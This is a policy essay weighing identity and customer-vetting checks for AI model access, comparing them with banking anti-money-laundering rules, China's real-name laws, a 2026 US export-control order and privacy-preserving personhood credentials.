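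OpenAI now lets people retry its identity check in some cases, and those who fail keep the access they already had. Anthropic lets rejected security applicants apply again after seven days with better evidence, and they keep any lower level of access they qualified for. But someone who fails OpenAI's check may not be told why, whereas a merchant on Mastercard's list of dropped merchants can find out why they were listed.

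### When the government asked about nationality

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

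Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Ordinary ID checks would not have been enough for such controls, because OpenAI and Anthropic both accept driving licences, and a US licence usually doesn't show whether its holder is a citizen. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from every user, including people who used its models through another company's app.

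Collecting customers' nationality also creates a new way to exclude them. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* reported that holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, had lost their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the New Zealand subscriber lived in a country where Anthropic does business but lost access because of a fact the company learned only by asking for ID.

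### China's real-name rules

China has gone much further than any of these companies. Since 2017 its Cybersecurity Law has required people to give their real identity for phone and internet service, and for services that let them post or send messages. In January 2023 a new rule extended this to "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter text, images, audio and video. These services must verify users through a phone number, an ID number, a business's registration code or a state identity service, and may not let unverified users publish. A phone number is enough because phone companies must check ID before issuing one.

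Even with checks at each of these points, criminals could get accounts in other people's names. In 2020 Chinese police began a campaign against people who sold or rented SIM cards and bank accounts to fraudsters, and a 2022 law against telecom fraud banned the trade. Registration gave the police someone to question, but often that person had only rented out an account for a little money.

South Korea's experience shows the privacy risk of identity checks. From 2007 it required large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular sites run by SK Communications, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement.

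### What bank identity rules have achieved

Banks check a customer's identity at the start, monitor payments afterwards and report suspicious ones to the government. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, studied 19 banks' work in 2017. The banks' software and staff produced about 16 million alerts, from which the banks filed roughly 640,000 reports. Law enforcement followed up about 4% of the typical bank's reports. If that share applied to all the reports, law enforcement would have followed up about 25,600, or one for every 625 alerts.

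The institute wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the real share is probably higher. But Europol, the EU's police agency, also found a low rate. It reported in 2017 that about 10% of reports from European banks and other firms led to further investigation, a share that had not changed since 2006. Authorities were confiscating about 1% of criminal profits, and in 2023 Europol still put the confiscated share below 2%.

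Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, went further in a 2020 article that asked whether the rules were the world's least effective policy experiment. He calculated that they affected less than 0.1% of criminal money, and that companies spent more than $100 on compliance for each dollar the authorities recovered. US institutions alone spend an estimated $40.7 billion a year on compliance.

These ratios are less reliable than they look, because nobody knows how much money criminals make. Recovered money is also a poor measure of success. A drug dealer who has to hide cash in a warehouse because no bank will take it is worse off, even if the police never find it. Defenders of the rules point instead to how often investigators use the reports. US officials said in the early 2020s that roughly 16% of the FBI's active investigations had a direct link to a bank's report. That shows the reports are useful,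 but not that the investigations would have failed without them or that the reports are worth their cost.

The evidence is better on whether intermediaries carry out the checks. In an experiment published in 2012, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up untraceable companies. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms that register companies for clients, in 182 countries. International standards called for those firms to identify their customers. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification, and 22% contained no request for any identification. A criminal could have written to several firms and picked one that didn't ask.

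Model providers would find it even harder than banks do to measure whether identity checks work, because they have no criminal money to recover and can't count the attacks they prevent. More identity data would help them link accounts, but a duty to report every suspicion would add to the false alarms they already struggle with.

### Four proposals for AI

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes how AI companies could adopt bank-style checks. The companies would verify a customer's identity, ask about the intended use, watch for activity that didn't match it and report anything suspicious to the police. People disagree about which customers should face such checks and which companies should carry them out.

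The broadest proposal would require ID from every API customer. The nationality order came close to requiring this for two models, though its purpose was export control. A universal check would make bans harder to evade. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, had a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI's system missed. Limiting each person to one account might have caught it, if OpenAI had also applied the limit to chat users. The check would also give fraud victims a named person to sue, unless the fraudster had used someone else's name.

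Relays would have to pay more people for their identities. If each person charged $20, the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to three Chinese companies would have cost $480,000, or three cents for each of their 16 million exchanges. That added cost could ruin a relay that sells access at 2% of the official price, but it would matter little to a company copying a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

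Identity checks would also burden honest customers. If a provider checked 10 million people and wrongly failed 1% of them, it would have to help 100,000 people prove their identity or lose them as customers. Someone planning a first crime would still pass, because a valid passport doesn't show what its holder intends.

A narrower proposal would check only people who want dangerous capabilities. In BlueDot's supporting example, an AI company could help a security firm find flaws in a bank's systems so that the bank can fix them, but should not give the same help to an unknown organisation in North Korea. Microsoft's 2023 proposal also concentrated on sensitive uses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure for the most powerful models. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories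 can use other measures instead.

Because there are fewer applicants, a person can read each application. If 20,000 organisations applied and each review took an hour at $60, the reviews would cost $1.2 million, which a large provider could easily afford. But these checks would not prevent phishing, romance scams or most fake images, because ordinary models can produce those.

Freely downloadable models will eventually weaken this approach too, as they catch up with today's restricted ones. Anthropic describes its early restrictions on models capable of hacking as a way to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models reach everyone. BlueDot suggests relaxing the checks on a capability once society has adapted to it. That seems right, so providers should periodically review which capabilities still need protection.

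The third proposal puts the duty to check identities on gateways and resellers, which can hide their customers from the provider. CNAS supports a version of this for foreign gateways, backed by export restrictions. The Commerce Department's unfinished cloud rule would have required resellers of computing power to make similar checks.

The experiment with company registration firms suggests that intermediaries should not be trusted to check identities by themselves. Anthropic's security programme has a more promising arrangement. A customer who uses Claude through another company's platform gets a link from that platform and completes the check with Anthropic, so the platform doesn't need to collect passports and Anthropic doesn't have to trust the platform's judgement. But a duty on gateways to check customers would achieve nothing when somebody runs gateway software such as LiteLLM on their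 own computer, because the operator and the user are the same person.

The last proposal is that providers share what they know with one another and with the government. They have started in a limited way. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

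CNAS wants a larger forum, modelled on one that internet companies use against terrorist material, which would include companies outside the current AI forum, such as xAI. CNAS would leave out personal information about legitimate users, so the forum would share a list of suspicious activity rather than a list of banned people. A list of names like Mastercard's would catch more people who move between providers, but it would also spread one provider's mistakes to the rest.

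Recent US legislation has focused on AI models rather than their customers. A House bill introduced in June 2026 would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed by California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. A government could learn about a serious incident under such laws without receiving regular reports on individual users.

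| Question | ID for every API account | Vetting for dangerous capabilities | Checks by gateways and resellers | Shared lists and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which misuse would it stop? | Repeat abuse by people who use their own names | Advanced hacking or weapons work by people with no credible reason for it | Abuse through lawful intermediaries | Abuse by known offenders who switch providers |
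| Would resale defeat it? | Often, because people sell their identities | Less easily, because there are fewer accounts to watch | Yes, if relays ignore the duty | Partly, because a relay can use new names |
| Whom would it wrongly exclude? | People without accepted documents, or from excluded countries | New firms and people who work alone | Customers of small gateways that can't afford the checks | Anyone a provider lists by mistake |
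| What is the privacy risk? | Very high, since it links everyone's requests to a name | Lower, since it affects fewer people | More companies may hold ID documents | An error or leak spreads to other companies or the police |
| Do downloadable models make it pointless? | Largely, for simple fraud | Not while restricted models are clearly better | Largely, for simple fraud | Yes, for offenders who can run their own model |
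| How could a refused customer appeal? | Through staff who can override the software | By applying again with evidence of their work | To the gateway, then to the provider | To someone other than the company that listed them |

Vetting users who seek access to dangerous capabilities has the strongest case, mainly because it affects the fewest people and covers what they do as well as who they are. Checks by gateways are a useful addition when the provider can confirm the results itself. The case for requiring ID from every user is much weaker, because it would collect the most personal data and the misuse it could best prevent is the easiest to carry out with a downloaded model.

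### Can a provider check people without learning who they are?

On evasion, supporters of wider checks can reasonably argue that a check doesn't have to stop everyone, since even a modest obstacle may deter a casual fraudster. They can also answer the privacy objection with "personhood credentials", a technical approach that Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed in 2024. These credentials would let people prove online that they are real without revealing their names.

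Suppose a government office checks someone's passport once and puts a credential on that person's phone. When the person opens an account with OpenAI, the phone combines a secret number with OpenAI's name to produce a code. It sends OpenAI the code with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the code came from a valid credential without revealing whose it was. The same person always gets the same code at OpenAI, so OpenAI could recognise someone it had banned. Anthropic would receive a different code for that person, so the two companies couldn't use the codes to match their records.

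A similar credential could show that someone was over 18 or worked for an accredited testing firm. Providers would then not need to hold millions of passport images, and a breach like South Korea's would reveal much less.

But giving each person a different code for each provider would also prevent providers from sharing a list of banned customers. A single code per person would make the list possible, but companies could use it to link that person's accounts. The designers would have to choose between a shared ban list and keeping accounts unlinked, perhaps allowing a shared code only for the most dangerous capabilities.

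A fraud victim could not sue a user known only by a code. The office that issued the credential could keep a record of names and reveal one when a court ordered it, though users would have to trust the office to protect that record. China's national online identity service, which opened to the public in July 2025, similarly lets people sign in to an app without giving the app their name or ID number, but the state still knows who they are.

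Credentials also don't prevent resale, because holders could sign in and let strangers use the account, as people in China rented out SIM cards registered in their own names. The provider could ban the holder's code permanently, so each rented identity would be useful only once. That is a stronger penalty than closing an ordinary account, but it would also make a mistaken ban more harmful, because an honest person couldn't open another account.
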